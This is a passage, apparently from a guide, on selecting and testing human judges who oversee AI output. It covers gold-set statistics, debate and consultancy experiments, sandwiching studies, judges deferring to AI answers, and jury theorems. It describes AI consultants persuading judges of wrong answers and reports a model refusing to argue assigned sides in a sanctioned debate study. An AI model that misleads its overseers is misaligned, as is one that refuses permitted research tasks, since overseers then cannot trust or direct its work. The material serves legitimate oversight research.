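The exam's admission rule probably made wrong official answers more common. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, and the question gets in. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models match the official answer on 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound and 5 faulty questions get in, so about 21% of the finished test is faulty. An organiser who makes a gold set harder by keeping the questions that most judges miss will raise the share of wrong official answers in the same way.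 It is safer to have at least two specialists answer each question separately, let them and the author discuss any disagreement, and drop the questions they cannot settle.

### How many gold questions are enough

A judge's score on a short test is a rough measurement. If the judge's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, about 95% of scores will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. For a judge who is right 80% of the time and answers 50 questions, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way. The judge could easily score 70% or 90%. Cutting the margin to five points takes about 246 questions.

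Comparing two judges takes more, since both scores are uncertain. If they answer separate sets of questions, the number each must answer is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal judges (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Telling a judge who is 80% accurate from one who is 70% accurate takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 questions per judge. Telling a 90% accurate judge from a 70% accurate one takes only about 59.

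Giving two judges the same questions can reduce the number each must answer, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. If only the first is right on 15% of questions and only the second on 5%, about 155 shared questions are enough to detect the difference in accuracy. If their errors are independent, sharing questions doesn't reduce the number each judge must answer.

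Wrong official answers further increase the number of questions needed to tell judges apart. On yes-or-no questions, if a share e of the official answers are wrong, a judge with accuracy p is expected to score p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With e at 10%, the 90% judge scores 82% and the 70% judge 66%, and telling them apart takes about 114 questions each instead of 59. A perfect judge would score 90%, but someone who shared the question-writers' misconceptions could score higher.

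The gold set also needs enough flawed items to measure sensitivity. If one item in ten is flawed, a set of 50 contains only five flawed items, which is far too few. If half are flawed, there are 25 of each kind, and a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points. But judges who notice that half of the test items are flawed may start flagging more of everything, so the organiser should mix the gold items into a larger batch of ordinary work.

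Good gold questions are expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, and a typical question took about two hours of skilled people's time at almost $100 an hour. At $200 a question, a set of 50 would cost $10,000 and a set of 290 would cost $58,000. The organiser can spread that cost by reusing the questions with many judges, but each reuse increases the chance that the answers leak. For most panels, it is more realistic to use gold questions to remove very weak judges than to rank the good ones.

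### Choosing judges by their record

A judge's rank depends on luck as well as skill. If 20 judges who are all right 80% of the time each answer 50 questions, the top scorer will get about 90%. An organiser should therefore move each score towards the group's average before relying on it. If the candidates' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of five points, a candidate who scores 90% on 50 questions probably has a true accuracy of about 81%.

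Picking several judges with good records is one way to protect against luck. In their 2014 paper *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked judges by a cue to ability, such as the accuracy of their recent estimates, and averaged the top five. Using simulations and 90 existing datasets, they compared this "select crowd" with the average of everyone and with the single judge who seemed best. Averaging everyone worked well when the judges had similar skill and their errors fell on both sides of the truth, while relying on one person worked well when that person was much better than the rest. The select crowd was accurate in a wide range of conditions, which helps an organiser who does not know which condition applies. In three further experiments, people disliked averages of a whole crowd but were willing to use a select crowd.

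The judges in that research estimated quantities, so one person's overestimate could offset another's underestimate. Errors in pass-or-fail verdicts cancel out less well, and five top scorers with the same training may miss the same flaws. Five judges is a reasonable starting point for a panel, but it won't be the right number for every task.

Budescu and Chen's 2015 paper *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* defines a judge's contribution score as the crowd's accuracy with that judge minus its accuracy without them, averaged over questions with known answers. Suppose the true value is 100, three judges say 120 and a fourth says 70. The fourth judge is the least accurate but contributes the most on this question, because including them moves the crowd's average from 120 to 107.5 and cuts its error from 20 to 7.5.

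Budescu and Chen tested the idea on 1,233 people who had forecast almost 200 current events. They dropped everyone whose contribution was negative and weighted the others by their contributions. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than an unweighted average or one weighted by individual accuracy, and they found the same with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. The method worked mostly because it identified people who consistently outperformed the crowd, so it does not justify hiring contrarians. A contribution score also depends on who else is on the panel, so the organiser has to recalculate it if the other members change.

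### When to trust confidence

A judge's confidence can help identify the better judge when there are no gold questions and no track record. In the 2012 paper *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat paired people who had made the same visual judgements separately and had never spoken to each other. For each item, he used the more confident member's answer as the pair's answer. The pairs did better than their better member did alone.

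On items that most people got wrong, the same rule did worse than the better member. Koriat's explanation is that confidence reflects how many others would choose the same answer, whether or not it is right. A person considers the reasons that come to mind and feels sure if nearly all of them favor one answer. Other people think of much the same reasons, so they tend to reach the same answer just as confidently. The more confident judge is therefore the more typical one, and is the better judge only when the popular answer is right.

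Suppose that following the more confident judge gives the right verdict on 90% of the items that most people get right, and on 25% of those that most people get wrong. If most people get one item in ten wrong, the rule is right 83.5% of the time. If they get half wrong, it is right 57.5% of the time. Training an AI on human approval can increase the share of items that most people get wrong, because it leaves the errors that reviewers miss. An organiser can check whether confidence is misleading on such items by using gold questions that the majority missed. If the most confident judges also get those wrong, the organiser should not use confidence to decide difficult cases.

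### Checking care without known answers

Many comparisons used in training have no official answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examine how a company could still tell whether a judge is trying. In their model, a judge considers a share η of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company can have a specialist label some of the same items, or give the judge some items twice. The chances of a match are

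- with the specialist's label: 1/2 + cη/2;
- with the judge's own earlier label: 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2.

Here c measures how strongly the judge's and the specialist's preferences align. It is near 0 when most items are close calls. δ is the chance that even a careful judge has to guess on the second viewing.

Suppose c is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, and the company wants to know whether a judge is careful on 95% of items or 80%. The judge would match the specialist on 64% of items in the first case and 62% in the second. On repeated items, the rates would be 93% and 86%. Telling the two cases apart with the same significance and power as before would take about 3,600 specialist labels but only 180 repeats.

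Liu and colleagues also made estimates from four real preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test by specialists needed roughly 100 to 500 items per judge to reduce its errors to a reasonable level. They point out that a company that can afford that much specialist time could have the specialists do the labelling.

Showing judges the same pair of replies twice works well here because careless judges in the model choose at random. A real careless judge might always choose the longer reply, which takes no thought and is perfectly consistent. Swapping the order of the replies the second time catches a judge who always picks the one on the left, but not one who always picks the longer one. Repeated pairs therefore need to be combined with at least a few gold items, which have known answers, such as pairs in which the longer reply is plainly false.

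### Training, feedback and pay

An organiser can improve judges as well as select them. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a model drafted detailed captions for short videos and judges wrote critiques telling it what to fix. More than 600 people applied, most of them with experience in film, games or similar work. They studied definitions of terms such as "dolly zoom" and took multiple-choice exams with a pass mark of 90%. The paper gives differing figures for how many passed screening, from 3% of applicants to about 100 people. About 20 went on to work on captions, and eight of them became reviewers who checked the others' work.

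Training the judges cost more than examining them, and Cen and colleagues name it as their largest single cost. A new judge typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. A few motivated people without a professional background reached the same level after more than three months. Before working on real captions, judges practised on 100 gold captions and compared their critiques with the experts' versions.

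Judges earned $30 for a set of ten videos. They lost $5, $10 or $15 if their accuracy on any task fell to 70%, 50% or 30%, and gained $5 if they reached 90% on every task. At the reported 15 minutes per video, the base rate is about $12 an hour. Judges who completed three good sets in a row could become reviewers. Reviewers earned between $15 and $35 a set, with higher pay when the judge had made more errors. This gave them a reason to look hard for errors, but also to invent them. Judges could therefore appeal, and managers spot-checked the reviewers and suspended anyone with three serious failures.

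The second check seems to have been worthwhile. A model trained on the judges' original critiques picked the better of two captions 73.1% of the time, and one trained on the reviewed critiques did so 89.8% of the time. The test captions had gone through the same review, which may favour the second model. The comparison also does not show whether the exams, promotions or bonuses helped, since Cen and colleagues did not vary them.

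Liu and colleagues compare, in theory, two simple contracts for paying judges. One pays a fixed bonus to judges whose score passes a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to the score. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it could see each judge's effort. If the company checks four times as many items, the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its size under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the threshold bonus. This holds when judges can choose any level of effort. If they can only choose between a few fixed levels, earlier theory favours the threshold bonus. These results describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 checks a month. Both contracts reward whatever the company measures, including consistent use of a lazy rule.

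Direct feedback may matter as much as money. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups who wrote and corrected conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. Seven people inside the company could message the researchers and get immediate replies. Forty people outside it received instructions and feedback through an intermediary. In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy, with an average of 1.5 corrected answers per conversation in the inside group and 1.1 in the outside group. After feedback, the averages rose to 7.0 and 3.0. Reviewers later kept 87% of the inside group's conversations (110 of 127) and 69% of the outside group's (173 of 251).

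The similar starting point makes feedback a plausible cause, but the groups differed in other ways. Most insiders who described their background had at least five years' experience, while most outsiders had under three. The company paid insiders by the hour but paid outsiders for each accepted conversation, which encourages speed. The outsiders also produced over three times as many conversations during the year, so an organiser who needs volume may accept their lower pass rate and budget for more review.

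### When test scores stop predicting real work

The simplest way to build a gold set is to collect items on which earlier judges all agreed, but these items tend to be easy. Suppose a specialist is right on 98% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, while a novice is right on 95% and 50%. On an easy gold set, they score almost the same. If half the real work is hard, the specialist will be right 89% of the time and the novice 72.5%. To avoid hiding this gap, the organiser can draw gold items at random from the real work and pay specialists to decide the correct answers, including those to the hard items.

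Leaked answers also hide differences between judges. A judge who is right 60% of the time but has seen the answers to 20 of the 50 gold questions will score about 76%. Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions to detect models that have learned the public ones, and the same method works for people. If a judge does much better on old gold questions than on new ones, the old answers have probably leaked.

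Chatbots have made it harder to keep test answers from judges, because a chatbot can supply many of them even if nobody has leaked the test. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated" as a test of models. A novice who takes such a test at home and pastes the questions into a chatbot could outscore most specialists. The 34% that non-specialists once scored with web searches therefore doesn't predict what an unsupervised applicant would score today. To measure what judges know unaided, the organiser has to supervise the test. If judges will have an AI assistant in the job, they should have the same one in the test.

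Even an accurate score applies only to the subject the questions covered. GPQA's non-specialists would have scored very well on questions from their own fields. Someone hired to check AI answers in five subjects therefore needs gold questions in each. With 40 questions per subject, an 80% score has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is too wide to rank good judges, but narrow enough to identify a good chemist who does little better than guess on law questions.

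## What novices can judge with AI help

Specialists' time is scarce, so an organiser may give novices an AI assistant, hoping that the pair can judge what the novice couldn't alone. Whether this works depends on what the novice lacks. A judge who hasn't had time to read a contract needs different help from one who can't understand it, or one who had already decided before reading it.

### How a sandwiching experiment works

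Methods for overseeing a system that knows more than any person are hard to test, because nobody can tell whether the overseers reached the right answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this. Researchers choose a task that a model could do better than novices but worse than specialists, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The novices then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists or anything specialists have written. The specialists check the results only after the novices are satisfied.

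Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one doctor, but also much outdated research and uninformed chatter. People without medical training might ask it the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Specialists then check how often that method fails and how harmful the failures would be, and the researchers can then try a better one. The eventual aim is a method that novices can get right on the first attempt, because no specialist could check the answers of a model that outperforms them all.

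In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified experiment of this kind. The novices could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. One group of five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another group of five answered 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading test, about stories of around 5,000 words. This second group had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters, very weak by today's standards.

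| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, pooled by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, pooled by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

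The table covers only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group, because these two already outperformed the model without help and sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model. One had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were just very good at trivia and speed-reading. They may be the most interesting people in the experiment for somebody choosing judges, because each of them, working alone, outscored the pooled verdicts of four people with the assistant.

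The assistant also made people overconfident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. When the four people's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. Pooling four votes added nine points on MMLU when people worked alone but only three when they used the same assistant, as one would expect if it misled them all in the same way. The opposite happened on QuALITY, and 100 questions are too few to draw firm conclusions from either comparison.

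### Knowing the answer or deferring to the model

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these conversations and suggested a simpler explanation than skilled questioning. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, those who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was larger, 3.6 compared with 5.8. If cross-examining the model had helped, one might expect people who had longer conversations to do better. But hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring.

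A short calculation shows that deferring could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. A score of 57.2% alone then implies that k is about 43%. If this person keeps those answers and copies the model on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of them, the expected score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76.

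People with the model actually scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, but they scored 76.8%. There, people could check the model's claims by asking it for a quotation and looking it up in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result.

If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the rest, the strategy beats the model alone by k(1 − m), where k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy. When k is 43%, the advantage is 18 points over a model that is right 57% of the time, but only two points over one that is right 95% of the time. There is no advantage if the model correctly answers every question the person knows. On GPQA, where GPT-6 Astra far outscores non-specialists with web access, the advantage would be less than half a point.

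### When people know less than the model

To test people without this advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know: medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered one question per subject. They chose between two answers, talked to a chatbot, and then chose again. The paper names the chatbot as GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others. The chatbot's answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

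People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation. Copying the chatbot would have scored 75%. Each person faced one wrong answer from the chatbot, 192 in all, and people got 72 of those questions right, a sensitivity of 38% in the terms used for auditors. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of the chatbot's 576 right answers, so doubting it lowered their score slightly. The 72 successes overstate their skill, because in 20 of them the chatbot argued for the right answer in that conversation. In 40, people caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

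Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Overall, they scored 73%, which was not reliably better than the others' 69%. They did better than the others when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions at $17.50 a question. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer (right 75% of the time), gave a new probability, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They did no better than the other half, scoring 73% against 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a novice.

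After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a wrong legal answer may state five rules correctly and misapply the sixth. Someone who checks only the first five will trust the conclusion more without having tested it. The first 67 people were told to spend any spare time verifying the AI's claims, which may have made this worse. But the pattern persisted among the other 39, who were not told this and earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

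Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against four to six. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who always copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so its answers may have pulled both strong and weak judges towards that figure. This is uncertain because the group was small and not randomly assigned. If the effect is real, a panel that shows everyone the same AI answer loses much of the benefit of having its best judges.

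The results fit a review of 106 earlier experiments (Vaccaro et al., 2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite. In that review, people working with an AI tended to beat both the AI alone and people alone when the people were better than the AI, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In those experiments the AI usually gave its own best answer. Debate experiments instead make someone argue for the wrong answer. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

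In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters to stand in for AI systems more skilled than any available at the time. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns debating and judging. Each question concerned a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When AI debaters replaced the people, the figures were 78% and 80%, which was not a reliable difference.

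AI consultants in 2023 were bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When the AI argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Giving both answers 50% at the start scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3 before any deduction for length, so a few confident mistakes are costly. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings. By this measure they would have done better to toss a coin at the start, even though they were right at least 74% of the time.

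The judges also differed in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their debates right between them, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. Some of that could be luck, since a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, and there were up to 19 judges. But Michael and colleagues traced many of the wrong verdicts in debates to habits that training could change. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and after any change of mind.

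In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters. Human judges who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive lowered it. The 88% comes from a selected group of judges, since Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how far they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts.

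The judges in both studies had the ability to decide the questions but lacked information. A genuine quotation can settle a dispute about a story because anyone can understand it, but a genuine line from a surgical textbook may not settle a dispute for a reader who can't tell whether it applies.

### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to test that harder case in two pilots, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. In the pilots, five people with no programming experience saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. They could question one or two AI systems and search the web. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies.

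| Pilot | Debaters and consultants | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier programs | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder programs | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

Consultancy did better, but the team stopped the project because it didn't consider the test valid. A fair test of oversight needs an AI that can exploit what the judge doesn't know, and the AIs in this one could not. For example, one program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in a text, so it returns 0 for "Hello world". The consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition metaphorically, which the judge found suspicious without knowing any code. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for wrong answers if its instructions included any hint of misleading someone. It was more willing to do so on the harder programs, but there it also made mistakes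 when defending right answers.

The judges relied mostly on clues like contradictions and evasions, which a more capable liar would avoid. They rarely searched the web, and some of their searches were for variable names, which mean nothing outside the program. People who lack a skill may not know what to look up. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same program, a small example of correlated errors. Each cell had only ten verdicts, though, so even a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

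### Judges who already hold a view

In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, the mainstream and sceptical judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave a verdict before and after each one. The AI systems argued from published sources, and the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges, to 71.1% for those with mainstream views and 69.0% for those with sceptical views. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a 15.2-point advantage for debate among mainstream judges, but this is the difference between the two final scores, and about half of it comes from the drop in accuracy under consultancy. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance.

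Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct verdict, mainstream judges kept it 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. Sceptics may have kept it more often because people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI, though the study didn't test this. If so, a trait that makes someone worse at judging the subject can also help them judge the assistant.

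Debate also improved calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always answered "50%" would have scored 0.25.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a weaker model stand in for the human judge. Kenton and colleagues did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than on questions about texts hidden from the judge. They also tried a fairer form of consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. Compared with this, adding an opponent gave no consistent gain overall, because judges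 did better when the model was wrong but worse when it was right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps only sometimes. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

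Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims by working through the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked solutions less often under debate. One of them had verified the solution in at least 67% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in at most 31% under debate. Five pairings are too few to establish that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge, but it makes sense, since an adviser who knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

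In the pairings where the judge's score rose, it ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect only caught up with the critic, so it would probably miss whatever the critic missed. One critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no meaningful gain from debate when GPT-5-mini debated before a GPT-5-nano judge, or with a similar pair of small Qwen models.

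AI judges used as stand-ins for people can give a false picture of how people would perform. In the study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Consultancy raised their accuracy by only 6 points, but it raised people's by 18. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. An AI judge may also have already learned the answer, and its performance doesn't suffer from boredom.

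An AI judge given a person's traits and beliefs doesn't reliably predict that person's verdicts. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their participants and had it judge the same debates. These personas were right 78.5% of the time, against 70.1% for the people, so they may have been better judges. But they agreed with the person they imitated on only 66.1% of verdicts, and two judges with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on about 61%. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, on 67.9% of verdicts. AI judges are useful for screening many designs cheaply, but the organiser should then test the most promising ones on people.

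### Matching the help to the gap

The strongest results with people come from cases where the judge lacks time or information and the AI can point to something the judge can check. The evidence on judges' prior beliefs is encouraging but comes from one topic. When judges lack skill, no experiment here shows that people with AI help reliably outperform a capable AI giving its own best answer.

| What the judge lacks | Help worth trying | When to bring in a specialist |
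|---|---|---|
| Time to read | A model that finds and quotes the relevant passage | The passage needs expert interpretation |
| Access to the text | Opposing debaters, with software that verifies quotations | The debaters dispute what a quotation implies |
| An open mind | Arguments for both sides, after a first verdict | The judge won't engage with one side |
| Skill in the subject | A critic that outperforms the judges on gold questions | By default, until tests show that the pair catches wrong answers |

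An organiser can use the test in the last row to check in advance whether the condition that Elasky and colleagues found holds. If novices alone classify 70% of a gold set correctly, a critic that gets 72% right on its own isn't worth adding. A critic that gets 85% right might be, and the organiser can then test whether the novices make use of it.

### What to compare the pair with

A score for judges with AI help means little without at least these comparisons.

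1. The judge alone, with the same time and the same access to the web. The ten unaided researchers did as well as people who had GPT-4's answers.
2. The model alone, with good prompting. In the 2022 experiment, a person with the model beat the model by 18 points on MMLU when the researchers asked it directly, but by only 10 when they used the best method they had.
3. Plain deference, meaning the score of someone who accepts whatever answer the assistant shows.

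A judge who always agrees with an AI consultant can score very differently from the model answering alone. If an experimenter assigns the consultant a side at random, always agreeing is right half the time, so 84% accuracy looks impressive. In ordinary use, the model gives its best answer. If that answer is right 95% of the time, always agreeing also scores 95%, and judges who reach 84% are making the results worse. According to Recchia and colleagues, no published method had yet been shown to beat this kind of deference with human judges and a modern frontier model.

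### Telling deference from oversight

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge is simply deferring to the model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A judge who approves them all is 95% accurate. Another judge, who catches 30 of the wrong answers but also rejects 38 right ones, is 94.2% accurate. The second judge scores lower but cuts the share of errors among approved answers from 5% to about 2%, and leaves a specialist only the 68 rejected answers to review.

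The most direct test is therefore to score judges separately on items where the assistant is wrong. As with any gold set, the organiser may have to plant some of these items, in this case persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Crude errors would make the judges look better than they are, as the code pilots showed.

Another test is to record the judge's verdict before and after they see the assistant's answer. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who began with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. A judge who simply deferred would switch equally often in both cases, so the 24-point difference shows some ability to tell good advice from bad.

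If nobody knows the right answers, the organiser can test how much the AI sways judges by showing some an AI argument for answer A and others an equally polished argument for answer B. Suppose 80% choose A when the AI argues for A, and 30% choose A when it argues for B. Switching the AI's side has moved the result by 50 percentage points. The organiser should tell judges beforehand that some arguments may be for wrong answers, and shouldn't use verdicts from this test as labels.

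If a varied panel's scores converge on the assistant's own accuracy once judges can use it, or if judges grow more confident in planted wrong answers the longer they research them, the panel is probably deferring to the assistant. One remedy to test is to have judges write down, before they see the AI's answer, what evidence would show that each option is wrong, and then look for that evidence first.

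## Choosing the size and mixture of a panel

Once an organiser knows roughly how good each candidate is, they need to decide how many judges should see each item and which judges to combine. The mathematics for this goes back to 1785, when the French philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out the assumptions behind Condorcet's result. There are two options, one of them right. Every judge picks the right one with the same probability p, the judges err independently, and the option with more votes wins. For an odd number of judges n, the majority is right with probability

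P_n = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero.

If five judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right on 68.3% of items (all five judges are right on 7.8%, exactly four on 25.9% and exactly three on 34.6%). With eleven such judges, the majority is right on 75.3%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right on 31.7% of items with five judges and 24.7% with eleven.

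A larger panel is a poor substitute for more accurate judges. Five judges who are each 80% accurate reach 94.2% accuracy together. Matching that takes about 15 judges who are each 70% accurate, or about 60 who are each 60% accurate.

Real panels usually violate two assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, equal skill and independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, later theorists have tried to rescue Condorcet's conclusions with better assumptions, but have also derived rival results, including some in which a small panel is best.

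### Judges of unequal skill

A panel might have one specialist who is right 90% of the time and four novices who are each right 60% of the time, all voting independently, with three votes needed to win.

1. When the specialist is right, at least two of the four novices must also be right. The chance of that is 82.1%.
2. When the specialist is wrong, at least three novices must be right. The chance of that is 47.5%.
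3. The majority's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475, or 78.6%.

The specialist alone would have scored 90%, so adding the novices lowered accuracy by more than 11 points. With a specialist at 80% and four novices at 70%, the same steps give 0.8 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 0.652, or 86.3%, which is better than any member alone. The second panel scores higher despite its weaker specialist because its members are closer in skill.

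The next table shows how good a specialist has to be before four novices make the majority worse than the specialist alone.

| Accuracy of each of the four novices | The specialist does better alone above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 65% | 82% |
| 70% | 89% |
| 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 97% |

Adding still more novices eventually helps, but slowly. The 90% specialist would need more than 30 colleagues at 60% before the majority got back to 90%. Grofman and colleagues state that the accuracy of a panel of independent judges approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided their average accuracy is above one half, however unevenly skill is spread. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) gives the proof. A small panel can be wrong more often than right even when its average is above one half. For example, one perfect judge and two who are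 right 28% of the time average 52%, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time.

This assumes the organiser knows who the specialist is. Picking one of the first panel's five members at random would give 66% accuracy on average, so an organiser who can't tell them apart does better with a majority vote, at 78.6%. Past results don't reliably identify the specialist. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes an economist whose forecasts were outstanding in the second half of 2005 but ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation in the next half-year. An organiser who does know who the specialist is should let that person decide alone, find better colleagues, or give the specialist's vote more weight.

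### Judges who make the same mistakes

Independence is harder to secure than equal skill. Judges who attended the same courses or read the same misleading passage tend to make the same mistakes. Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion for large panels still holds when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is small enough.

Gold questions can show how far two judges' errors overlap. If the judges err on shares e₁ and e₂ of the items, and both err on a share b, the correlation between their errors is

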